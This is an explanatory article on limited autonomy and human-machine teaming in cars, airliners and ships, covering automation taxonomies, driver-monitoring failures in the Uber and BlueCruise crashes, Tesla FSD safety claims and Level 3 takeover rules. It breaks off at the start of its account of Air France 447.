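# Human-machine teaming in cars, aircraft and ships: limited autonomy today and how far military autonomy should go

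## What limited autonomy is and how the work is divided

In human-machine teaming, people and machines each do part of a task and adjust to each other. Much of modern transport already works this way. Many new cars can steer along a motorway lane while the driver watches the road. Airliners fly most of each trip on autopilot, and some can land in fog that hides the runway from the pilots. Cargo ships hold a plotted course for days with an officer on watch. Armed forces use human-machine teaming for weapons as well as vehicles. Many warships carry a gun that can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile faster than any sailor could.

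People keep a different part of the work in each of these cases. The driver watches, the pilot sets the goal and takes over if something fails, and the sailor decides beforehand whether the gun may fire by itself.

### Automation, autonomy and teaming

Automation is the broadest of the terms. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US aviation regulator, applies the term to any function that a person used to perform and a device now performs by itself, such as operating a lift.

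Autonomy is harder to define, and official bodies disagree about whether to use the word. SAE International, the engineering society behind the best-known scale of driving automation, avoids it in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) for two reasons. The first is that roboticists originally used "autonomous" for systems that make their own decisions, but in casual use it came to mean little more than "automated", which obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside communications. The second is that autonomy means self-government in law, but even the most advanced driving system obeys its users' commands.

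The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, kept the word "autonomous" but limited its meaning. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which is voluntary and has been in effect since July, uses the word for equipment or processes that can determine what to do without human intervention "under specified conditions" and that their makers have designed and verified for that purpose.

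Every vehicle in the opening examples has only task-specific autonomy, which means it can carry out one bounded task, such as keeping a lane or landing, without moment-to-moment human input. Each system is meant to work only in specified conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. For a car, these include the type of road, the weather, the light and the presence of lane markings, so a system that performs well on a dry motorway may be useless at a roundabout.

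"Uncrewed" means only that nobody is on board. A person on shore may be steering an uncrewed boat by hand, while a ship with a full crew can have functions that run without them. In its guidance *Autonomous and Remote-Control Functions* (2021), the American Bureau of Shipping, which inspects and certifies ships, warns against treating "autonomous" and "uncrewed" as the same thing.

Augmented intelligence is narrower than teaming. It means using AI to improve a person's perception, judgement or speed while the person still makes the decisions. For example, when a pilot has to divert, software might rank the nearby airports and let the pilot pick one. If the software instead picks the airport and begins the turn while the pilot watches, ready to object, the two are still a team, but the software has made the decision. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, uses a definition of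 "human-AI teaming" that includes systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight.

### Licklider's partnership

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed such a partnership before most of the technology existed. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* proposed coupling people and computers as closely as the fig tree and the insect it needs for pollination, which in turn needs the tree for food. In 1957 Licklider had logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of what he called thinking time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but it suggested a division of labour in which computers would do the routine preparation and people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results.

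Licklider distinguished this from systems that already existed in 1960, in which designers had tried to automate everything, failed, and left the remaining work to people. The people in those systems, he wrote, were there "more to help than to be helped". Yet his own scheme also left people to handle very improbable situations, which he reasoned were worth planning for because many small probabilities can add up to a large one. That job is difficult because someone who acts only in rare emergencies gets little practice for them, and human-machine teams have had this problem ever since.

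He did not expect the partnership to be permanent. He thought machines would eventually outdo the brain at most things, and a study group working on Air Force problems had guessed that machines alone could not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

### Four functions, each with its own setting

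Licklider divided the work by what each partner does well. The more influential division goes by stages of the task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split any task into four functions:

1. gathering information
2. analysing it, which includes working out what will happen next
3. choosing an action
4. carrying the action out

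Each of the four functions can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so describing a machine takes four settings, which can differ widely. A hospital monitor that sounds an alarm does the first function and some of the second, and leaves the rest to a nurse. Power steering does only part of the fourth.

For the third function, the model draws on a ten-step scale that Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At step one, the computer offers no help. At steps two to four, it lists the options, narrows them, and recommends one. At step five, it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At step six, it gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. Further up, it acts first and reports afterwards, and at step ten it decides everything and ignores the person.

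The model is intended as a design tool. A designer proposes a setting for each function, then asks whether it would change the remaining person's workload, weaken their situation awareness (their grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next), make them complacent or let their skills decay. Only then does the designer consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. The human effects come first because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A driver who no longer steers, for example, has to supervise the system that does.

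Shipping has adopted the scheme almost unchanged. The American Bureau of Shipping grades a ship's functions by who performs each of the four stages. In a "smart" function, the system monitors and analyses, and people decide and act. In a "semi-autonomous" function, deciding or acting still depends partly on people. In an "autonomous" function, the system performs all four stages. IMO defines a "control action" by the same four stages.

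The model describes machines better than it predicts how their operators will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, human-factors researchers who have debated the evidence for models like this, accept that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems and that predictions often fail to match real-life observations. Knowing that a system has a high setting for analysis and a low one for choice shows where to look for trouble, but not how much to expect.

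### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers in particular use a shorter list of three positions for the person. When a person is in the loop, the machine waits for approval before it acts. When a person is on the loop, the machine acts without waiting, but the person can stop it. When people are out of the loop, the machine acts and no one can intervene. Step five of the ladder is close to the first position, step six is close to the second, and step ten is the third.

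Leaving people out of the loop can be benign. An airbag inflates in a few hundredths of a second, without anyone approving it. A sea mine that explodes under a passing ship also acts without human approval, but much more is at stake.

The three labels describe what happens between choosing an action and carrying it out. They are weak because they leave out the first two functions, gathering and analysing information. A person who approves every action but knows only what the machine has gathered and analysed is in the loop, yet may have little basis for refusing. A person on the loop has little control if the action takes less time than reaching for the stop button. Human-factors researchers also use "out of the loop" for an operator who has lost track of what the machine is doing, which can happen even when the stop button works. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities,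 says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person also needs a workable role, with the training, alerts and means of override to perform it.

### Three scales that do not line up

Each field of civil transport has its own numbered scale.

| Scale | Steps | What it sorts by |
|---|---|---|
| SAE International, driving levels | 0: driver does everything. 1: system steers or controls speed. 2: system does both, driver watches the road. 3: system drives, person takes over on request. 4: system drives and handles its own failures, in limited conditions. 5: the same, wherever a person could drive | Who drives, who watches the road, who is the fallback |
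| IMO, degrees of ship autonomy (2018) | 1: automated processes and decision support, crew aboard. 2: remote control, crew aboard. 3: remote control, no crew. 4: fully autonomous | Where the people are, and whether they or the ship decide |
| EASA, AI levels | 0: gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions. 1: assists a person. 2: decides or acts under human oversight. 3: operates with limited or no real-time human intervention | The relation between an AI system and its user |

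Level numbers are not comparable across the car, aircraft and ship scales. In a car, "Level 3" means that somebody must be ready to take over when the system alerts them. In European aviation, it covers operations in which the user may be remote or not present at all, as EASA (2026) said in June when it opened draft guidance for comment. A car with no automation and nobody aboard, driven by a person over a radio link, is at Level 0, the bottom of SAE International's scale, because SAE counts a remote driver as a driver. A ship operated the same way is at degree three of four. The aviation scale covers only AI, so it excludes conventional autopilots, even though they may fly an aircraft for hours.

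SAE International insists that its levels describe different divisions of labour and do not rank systems by merit or sophistication. Airport shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades because almost nothing can get in their way on enclosed tracks, while a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. The manufacturer assigns a car's level according to what the design expects of the person, and no set of tests can establish it. The level stays the same even when the person fails to do what is expected, so someone asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still officially the fallback. Safety aids that act only for a moment, such as automatic emergency braking, are not covered by the scale because they do not change the driver's role.

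IMO used its four degrees of autonomy to review existing rules, but its new Code defines modes of operation instead. For each mode, the ship's documents should identify which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which person or software performs them, who supervises, and where those people are. In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, an article for the ship-certification company DNV, Kasimatis expects autonomy to arrive at sea one function at a time. If that is right, a regulator will learn very little from a single degree of autonomy assigned to a whole ship.

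### A car, an airliner and a gun

The four-function model can hold machines that none of these scales could hold together.

A lane-keeping system that only nudges the wheel when the driver drifts is not on SAE International's scale of driving automation. A system that steers continuously is at Level 1, or Level 2 if it also controls speed. A camera finds the lane markings and software works out where the car sits between them, so gathering and analysing information are automatic only for the car's position in its lane. The driver has to notice everything else, such as a lorry about to pull out. The driver also chooses the lane, while the software chooses the steering angle and a motor turns the wheel. The car is therefore highly automated at carrying out actions but only slightly automated at gathering information, which is an odd combination because the driver has to pay full attention while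 having little to do.

An airliner on autopilot has better information about itself. Instruments measure its height, speed, attitude and position, and computers continuously compare these with the path the pilots have selected. The autopilot then moves the controls. The pilots choose the path with air traffic controllers and decide what to do about a storm or a sick passenger. The autopilot's place in the model therefore depends on how one defines the task. It performs all four functions if the task is to hold 35,000 feet, but only most of the fourth and parts of the first two if the task is to get the passengers safely to Lisbon.

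The ship's gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, can perform all four functions. Its radar searches the sky, its computer judges whether an approaching object threatens the ship and selects it as a target, and the mounting aims and fires. In automatic mode no sailor approves the shot, but the crew chose the mode and can stop the gun, which puts them on the loop. In another mode the gun does everything up to the shot and then waits for a command, which puts the crew in the loop. Only one of the four functions is automated differently between the two modes. The gun is the most automated of these machines and has the smallest job, a few seconds of work against one kind of threat. None of the civil scales covers it. IMO excludes warships from its Code, and the US weapons directive classifies weapons by whether, once activated, they can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

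A high level of automation does not by itself determine what people still have to do. IMO wants the crew and remote operators of an autonomous ship to understand the system's outputs, supervise it and override it, and to be "always" able and prepared to take over without risk to the task. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a legal analysis of the draft text, Friedman (2026) finds this hard to reconcile with the Code's definition of autonomy and doubts that any function could be completely autonomous under it. The contradiction is smaller if "without human intervention" means that nobody needs to intervene, though somebody could. The person would then be on the loop, and the arrangement would depend on whether someone who has not been doing a task can take it over in time. That needs to be measured for cars, aircraft and weapons alike.

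## When the machine steers and a person watches

Before anyone can take over from the machine, somebody has to notice that something is wrong. In a Level 2 car, which steers and controls its own speed, the driver has to watch for problems the whole trip, even though the car works properly nearly all the time. Pilots and ships' officers have a similar job, usually with more training and more time to respond.

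### Inside a Level 2 car

Ford's BlueCruise is a good example because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot make rules, has already examined it in detail. The board's report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), covers two 2022 Mustang Mach-Es that hit stopped vehicles in early 2024, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia.

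The car has five radars, a camera at the top of the windscreen, and a satellite receiver with a detailed map. Software combines their readings into a model of the lane lines, the objects ahead and how fast each object is moving. It then plans a path along the middle of the lane and sets a speed, either the one the driver chose or a slower one that keeps a gap behind the car in front. It sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes, then repeats the cycle with fresh readings. The driver may let go of the wheel on motorways that Ford has approved, at up to 80 mph, but must keep watching the road.

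The system's one serious gap is that, above 65 mph, the cruise control does not slow for a stopped vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because sensors can mistake a distant sign or bridge support for a stopped car, and braking hard unnecessarily endangers whoever is behind. The choice is defensible if the driver is attentive. But Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect automatic emergency braking, a separate system, to respond to a stationary car at high speed in the dark either. That left the driver as the only dependable defence against hitting a stopped car, and because the owner's manual did not explain the limitation explicitly, the driver had no particular reason to know this.

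Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, instead uses eight cameras and no radar. The cameras feed a neural network that learned from examples of human driving and continuously works out a path. FSD turns at junctions, obeys traffic lights and handles roundabouts. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety submission to European regulators, acknowledges that FSD is still Level 2, because the driver remains responsible for watching the road and stepping in.

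### The same job in a cockpit and on a bridge

An airliner's autopilot and a ship's track-control system, which steers along a plotted route, divide the work in much the same way.

| | Level 2 car | Airliner on autopilot | Ship on track control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person sets | Speed and following gap; with FSD, a destination | Heading, height and speed, or a whole route | Waypoints, turning radius, permitted distance off the line |
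| The machine holds | Lane position, speed and gap | The selected path and speed | The line between waypoints, by moving the rudder |
| The person must check | Everything else on the road | The autopilot's mode, the actual path, weather, fuel | Other ships, water depth, whether the displayed position is right |
| Usual time to deal with a surprise | Seconds | Often minutes in cruise, seconds near the ground | Usually minutes |

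The last row explains much of why the arrangement has worked better in the air than on the road. Air traffic controllers normally keep airliners miles apart, and two trained pilots monitor the flight. The Mach-E in San Antonio was travelling at 33 metres per second, and its one driver was not required to have special training.

But having time does not help if nobody checks the right thing. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The cable to the satellite antenna had come loose soon after the ship left Bermuda. The receiver switched to estimating the position from speed and heading, and the autopilot followed the estimate for more than a day. The officers plotted the ship's position throughout, but they took it from that receiver and did not compare it with the independent radio-navigation set on the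 bridge. In its report, the NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation.

### Why watching is hard

During the Second World War the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948) describes his best-known experiment, in which people sat alone for two hours watching a pointer step around a blank dial once a second. Twelve times in each half-hour the pointer jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key. The share of double jumps they missed rose from about 16 per cent in the first half-hour to 26 per cent in the second, and then only to 28 per cent in the last. These percentages do not carry over to driving, because a motorway is more interesting than a blank dial, but a Level 2 driver may wait months for the event they have to catch.

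Fatigue of this kind is only part of the problem, because people also learn to trust a machine that works. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people operated a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some, the software's reliability stayed the same, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people whose software had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching the misses. When people had nothing to do except watch the gauges, they caught the misses very well.

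That last result suggests that complacency comes from competition for attention, since people stop checking a reliable system when they have something else to do. Drivers using a Level 2 system should have nothing else to do, but in practice their phones compete for their attention. This fits the field studies that the NTSB cites, which found that drivers handle phones and screens more, and look away from the road for longer, when a Level 2 system is on. One study found considerably more of this behavior with a newer system that could steer for longer stretches than with the same maker's earlier one, so improving a system can make drivers less attentive.

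Ten years before the complacency experiment, Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator to handle whatever they could not automate. They also ask the operator to check that the machine is working properly, though they installed it because it does the job better. Citing vigilance research, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source of information for much more than half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm could monitor it instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Skills also fade with disuse, so the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, may need the largest investment in training.

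### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving system. The company intended the system to drive eventually with nobody watching, so it was not a Level 2 product. Until then, an operator sat at the wheel to intervene, and that night the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had what was in practice a Level 2 driver's job.

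According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, the car's sensors picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It discarded the record of her earlier movement each time the label changed, so it failed to predict that she was walking into the car's path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second to respond, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

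This left the operator, Vasquez, to prevent the collision. Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down, towards a phone streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's failure to deal with operators' complacency among the contributing factors. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the NTSB's findings support Bainbridge's view that the job itself was badly designed.

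### Machines that watch the watcher

Carmakers have responded mainly by monitoring drivers. The older method measures the slight twisting force of hands on the steering wheel. BlueCruise's hands-on mode, for example, gives a first warning after 15 seconds without any force. But a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, and some drivers have hung weights on the wheel to imitate a hand.

A camera pointed at the driver's face is better. BlueCruise's camera sits on the steering column and tracks the head and eyes. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds, a warning appears on the display, usually with a chime. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous alarm and a vibration, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop. Some systems also lock out drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings. Tesla's December 2023 software update suspends steering assistance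 for these drivers.

The San Antonio crash best shows how such a monitor can work as designed and still fail. The Ford driver was following directions to a charging station. The NTSB reconstructed the last five seconds from the car's record: 1.4 seconds looking at the screen, 0.4 at the road, 1.6 at the screen, 0.4 at the road, 1 at the screen and 0.2 at the road. A glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to restart the five-second timer. The car recorded the driver as attentive and gave no warning in those five seconds, then hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph and killed its driver. Over the last half-minute, the Ford driver had looked away for 14 to 20 seconds and received two alerts, which got the driver to look up but not for long enough to see a stopped car.

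In the Philadelphia crash, which killed two people, the driver was impaired by alcohol, doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and probably using a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had a volunteer sit in the same position in another Mach-E and stare at a phone held in the same place. The monitor consistently registered him as looking through the windscreen.

Stricter designs exist. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, gives its top ratings only to cars with eye tracking. Its protocol calls for a warning when the driver looks away for three seconds at once, or for a total of ten seconds within any thirty. The count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two full seconds. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded the ten-second limit. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026, while the United States has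 no equivalent standard.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, began rating these safeguards in March 2024. Only one of the first 14 systems, from Lexus, reached "acceptable". General Motors' Super Cruise and one Nissan system were "marginal", and systems from Tesla, BMW, Ford, Mercedes-Benz and others were "poor", according to the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2024). IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* lists the common faults, including weak checks on where the driver is looking and reminders that are too late or too gentle.

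Tesla reports that only 2.5 per cent of 513 million lane changes with FSD in North America came within seven seconds after a driver-monitoring warning, and presents this as proof that drivers stay alert. But the figure covers only the inattention that the monitor detected, and the Ford crashes show how much a monitor can miss. In the same submission, Tesla asked European regulators to let FSD begin manoeuvres even while the car is warning a disengaged driver, which is hard to reconcile with its argument that monitoring enforces the driver's responsibility.

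The design of the steering may help keep drivers engaged where warnings do not. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver nudges the wheel within the lane, but Tesla's Autopilot and GM's Super Cruise stop centring the car. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports sizable differences between the two designs in a survey of 1,260 owners. Its lead author suggests that people hesitate to intervene if they will have to switch everything back on afterwards. A survey cannot establish that explanation, and the Ford drivers in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes did not steer at all.

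Ships have a cruder device, a bridge watch alarm, which international rules require on most sizeable vessels. The officer on watch has to reset it every 3 to 12 minutes, typically by pressing a button. If nobody does, a light flashes. After 15 seconds an alarm sounds on the bridge, after another 15 it sounds where the captain or a backup officer will hear it, and eventually it calls other crew. This is an advantage over private cars, which don't carry a relief driver. But the alarm works only if the crew keep it on. In 2015 the cargo ship *Lysblink Seaways* ran aground at full speed on the Scottish coast with an officer on watch who had been drinking. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that nobody had switched on the watch alarm. Even when it is on, the alarm is much better at detecting a sleeping officer than one who is awake and looking at a phone.

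### The safety record in 2026

Many drivers now use hands-free systems. Ford and General Motors offer theirs on approved motorways in North America. Tesla sells FSD in the United States, China, Canada, Australia and several other countries, and began offering it in Europe in 2026. By late August about 70,000 people were using it in the Netherlands, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium, according to EVwire.

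The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating Tesla's driver assistance since 2021, when it looked into a series of crashes in which cars using Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, hit parked emergency vehicles. CBT News reports that this investigation led to the December 2023 recall of more than 2 million cars to install software that checks and warns drivers more strictly. NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether the fix was good enough.

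Two later investigations concern FSD itself. NHTSA opened one of them, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), after 58 reports, including 14 crashes, of cars running red lights or entering the wrong lane. It covers about 2.9 million cars. The agency soon had 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four media reports, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla faces tough questions from US regulator as FSD probe widens*.

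The other investigation concerns glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its cameras could no longer see properly or warned the driver only immediately before impact. This kind of failure is especially dangerous for a driver because the car steers smoothly until its cameras can no longer see. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that in March the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars, the step required before it can seek a recall.

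The NTSB found that the probable cause of both BlueCruise crashes was the drivers' failure to respond, which it linked to overreliance on the automation. It also criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off emergency braking while BlueCruise is on, and for allowing cruise speeds up to 20 mph over the limit. Ford replied that the board had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KTVZ reported. That is true but doesn't address the board's criticism, which was about the design. NHTSA's BlueCruise investigation was still open in the spring, according to ArcaMax.

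Investigations count failures but don't measure how often the systems prevent a crash. Insurers can judge that better, and so far they have found little benefit. IIHS (2024) reported that partial automation in BMW and Nissan vehicles brought no additional safety benefit, and its president compared the technology to power windows. These were older systems, so the result may not apply to FSD. But the institute's researchers have found benefits from other features. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* reports fewer claims for Mazdas with crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking.

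Tesla's figures are far more favourable. The company counted 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles on FSD in North America, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Its executives have used such figures to claim that FSD is up to ten times safer than a human driver. Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method, and ten called the result misleading marketing (republished in Carrier Management, 2026).

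The largest error comes from comparing different kinds of crashes. Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag deployed, then compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of them milder. When a former NHTSA statistician used airbag crashes for both, the tenfold advantage, which covered Autopilot as well as FSD, fell to about threefold. Tesla says the tow-away figures are the closest match to its definition of a major collision, but Reuters reports that the same federal data also include airbag deployments.

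The remaining threefold gap does not measure how safe FSD is either. Teslas on US roads are 4.1 years old on average, against 12.8 years for all vehicles, and newer cars of every make crash less. People use FSD mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. They can also switch it off when traffic gets difficult, and a crash more than five seconds later does not count against it, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. The researchers told Reuters that because a person supervises FSD at all times, the figures compare one set of human drivers with another. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, avoids some of these problems by comparing its cars with human-driven ones in the same cities and on similar roads.

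A better comparison is between FSD and Teslas that people drive by hand with the same safety features. Tesla reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions with FSD, depending on the type of road. This comparison removes the difference in vehicle age and much of the difference in roads, and it is the strongest evidence in FSD's favour. Tesla concedes that it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or how difficult the situation was, and that drivers may choose to use FSD when conditions are easy. If its five-second rule applies here too, some crashes that began under FSD will also have been counted as manual driving. It is unclear whether a 40 per cent advantage would remain after accounting for these problems.

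Regulators have had to judge such claims with limited data of their own. EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026) reports that Tesla gave the disputed figures to the Dutch and Swedish authorities. NHTSA collects crash reports but does not require makers to say how many miles their cars have driven or how many are on the road, so outsiders cannot work out a crash rate for any Level 2 system from the federal reports. In a June letter from Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators asked the agency to require these numbers.

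## Handing control back to a person

Unlike a Level 2 driver, a Level 3 driver may read or play a game until the car issues a takeover request, the signal to resume control. Pilots face a similar demand when an autopilot disconnects, as do sailors when steering moves from one console to another. In each case, someone who was not controlling the vehicle has to start, often just when it has become difficult to control.

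### The steps of a takeover

The machine first has to detect that it is reaching a limit, such as missing lane markings or a crash ahead. It then alerts the driver with a sound, a light or a vibration. The driver perceives the signal, works out what it means, chooses a response, gets hands and feet into position, and steers or brakes (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*).

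Drivers can take the wheel before they understand what is happening. Most experiments measure the time until the driver's first input, which many define as turning the wheel by two degrees or pressing the brake a tenth of the way. By this measure, a driver who swerves towards an unseen lorry has taken back control. Driving competently again takes longer, because the driver also has to know which vehicles are nearby, what they are about to do, and how the car will respond.

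Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover took 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within the same study show what makes the difference:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, against not holding one | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against alert with no other task | 1.19 seconds slower |
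| Other traffic, against an empty road | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Looking at something hands-free, against no other task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| More time available, against less | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Second takeover, against the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Sound or vibration, against a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The results for closed eyes, traffic and type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. Drivers with more time take over more slowly because they use it to check their mirrors and adjust their seat. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, they took almost 20 seconds on average. A slow takeover is therefore not necessarily a poor one. A fast takeover can be a bad sign, since several studies found that drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

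The 2.72-second average is a poor guide to how much warning a car should give. It leaves out participants who never responded, and nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers face no physical danger. Crashes also depend on the slowest drivers, including any who have fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to name a safe warning time. Among the earlier reviews they discuss, one describes anything under seven seconds as too short for a fully distracted driver, and another describes ten seconds as adequate.

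Newer experiments look more closely at what the driver understands. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), from Delft University of Technology, examines how situation awareness and spare mental capacity affect the quality and speed of a takeover. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) compares warnings of 4, 8 and 12 seconds, using eye tracking and brain-activity sensors to follow the situation awareness of 37 participants. *When Context Dominates* (2026) varies the hazard (a pedestrian or a crash) and the driver's mental load.

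Taking over is still easier in these experiments than on a real journey. In the Delft study, the request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, and each participant took over nine times. People are already about a second faster on their second attempt, so a driver who has been watching a film for an hour and has never received a takeover request would probably do worse than these participants.

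### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

The main international rule for Level 3 driving is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads. It originally limited speeds to 60 km/h. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes.

The Regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The car keeps driving while the demand is active and must strengthen the warning within four seconds if the driver does not respond. After ten seconds without a response, it may begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which means switching on the hazard lights and slowing to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. The car may begin this manoeuvre sooner after a severe failure.

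The car travels a long way in that time, assuming constant speed:

| Speed | In 2.7 seconds | In 7 seconds | In 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 45 m | 117 m | 167 m |
| 95 km/h | 71 m | 185 m | 264 m |
| 130 km/h | 97 m | 253 m | 361 m |

If nobody responds at 130 km/h, the car needs at least another 163 metres to stop at that rate of braking, or about 520 metres in all. Car sensors cannot reliably detect a stationary lorry from that far away, so the Regulation requires the car to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent. The ten seconds are useful mainly for limits that the car can predict, such as the end of the approved motorway.

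A minimal-risk manoeuvre protects a driver who does nothing, but it does less for one who grabs the wheel too soon. The Regulation partly addresses this by having the car check that a driver who takes the wheel is also looking at the road or the mirrors, though the San Antonio crash showed that looking is weak evidence of understanding. The Regulation also requires the car's screens to shut off unrelated content as soon as the demand to take over begins. This doesn't affect a phone in the driver's hand, and holding a device is one of the things that slow people most.

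### The retreat from Level 3

Mercedes-Benz won German approval for Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, at the end of 2021 and brought it to Nevada and California in 2023. By late 2026, Mercedes had left the feature off the updated S-Class, its flagship, launched that January, and dropped it from the updated EQS. BMW, the other pioneer of Level 3 cars in Europe, left its version off its own flagship, the updated 7 Series, citing weak demand, but is still developing it, as Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*. Stellantis, which owns Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep, shelved its system in 2025 before putting it on sale, according to S&P Global (2026). By contrast, China's industry ministry approved two Level 3 models in December 2025 for trials on specified roads in Beijing and Chongqing.

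The carmakers' main complaint is that customers paid a lot for something they could seldom use. In the United States, Mercedes's Drive Pilot cost $2,500 a year and worked only on certain motorways, in daylight and good weather, at up to 40 mph, according to InsideEVs. Mercedes later raised the German limit to 95 km/h. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, conceded in November that being first with a technology does not guarantee meeting customers' needs, according to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report. Mercedes also accepted liability for crashes while the system was driving, which added to the cost. In the United States it had to get approval state by state, WardsAuto reports.

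None of these companies blamed drivers who failed to take over. But the handover problem may have contributed indirectly, because limiting a system to low speeds and good weather makes a takeover easier but the product less useful. The replacements from Mercedes and BMW are more capable Level 2 systems, which work on many more roads. Drivers have to watch the road again, which avoids the Level 3 handover.

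### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Shortly after 2:10 a.m. (UTC), ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The flight computers rejected the inconsistent readings and disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust. They also switched from "normal law", which prevents a pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which has fewer protections, as the Flight Safety Foundation explains.

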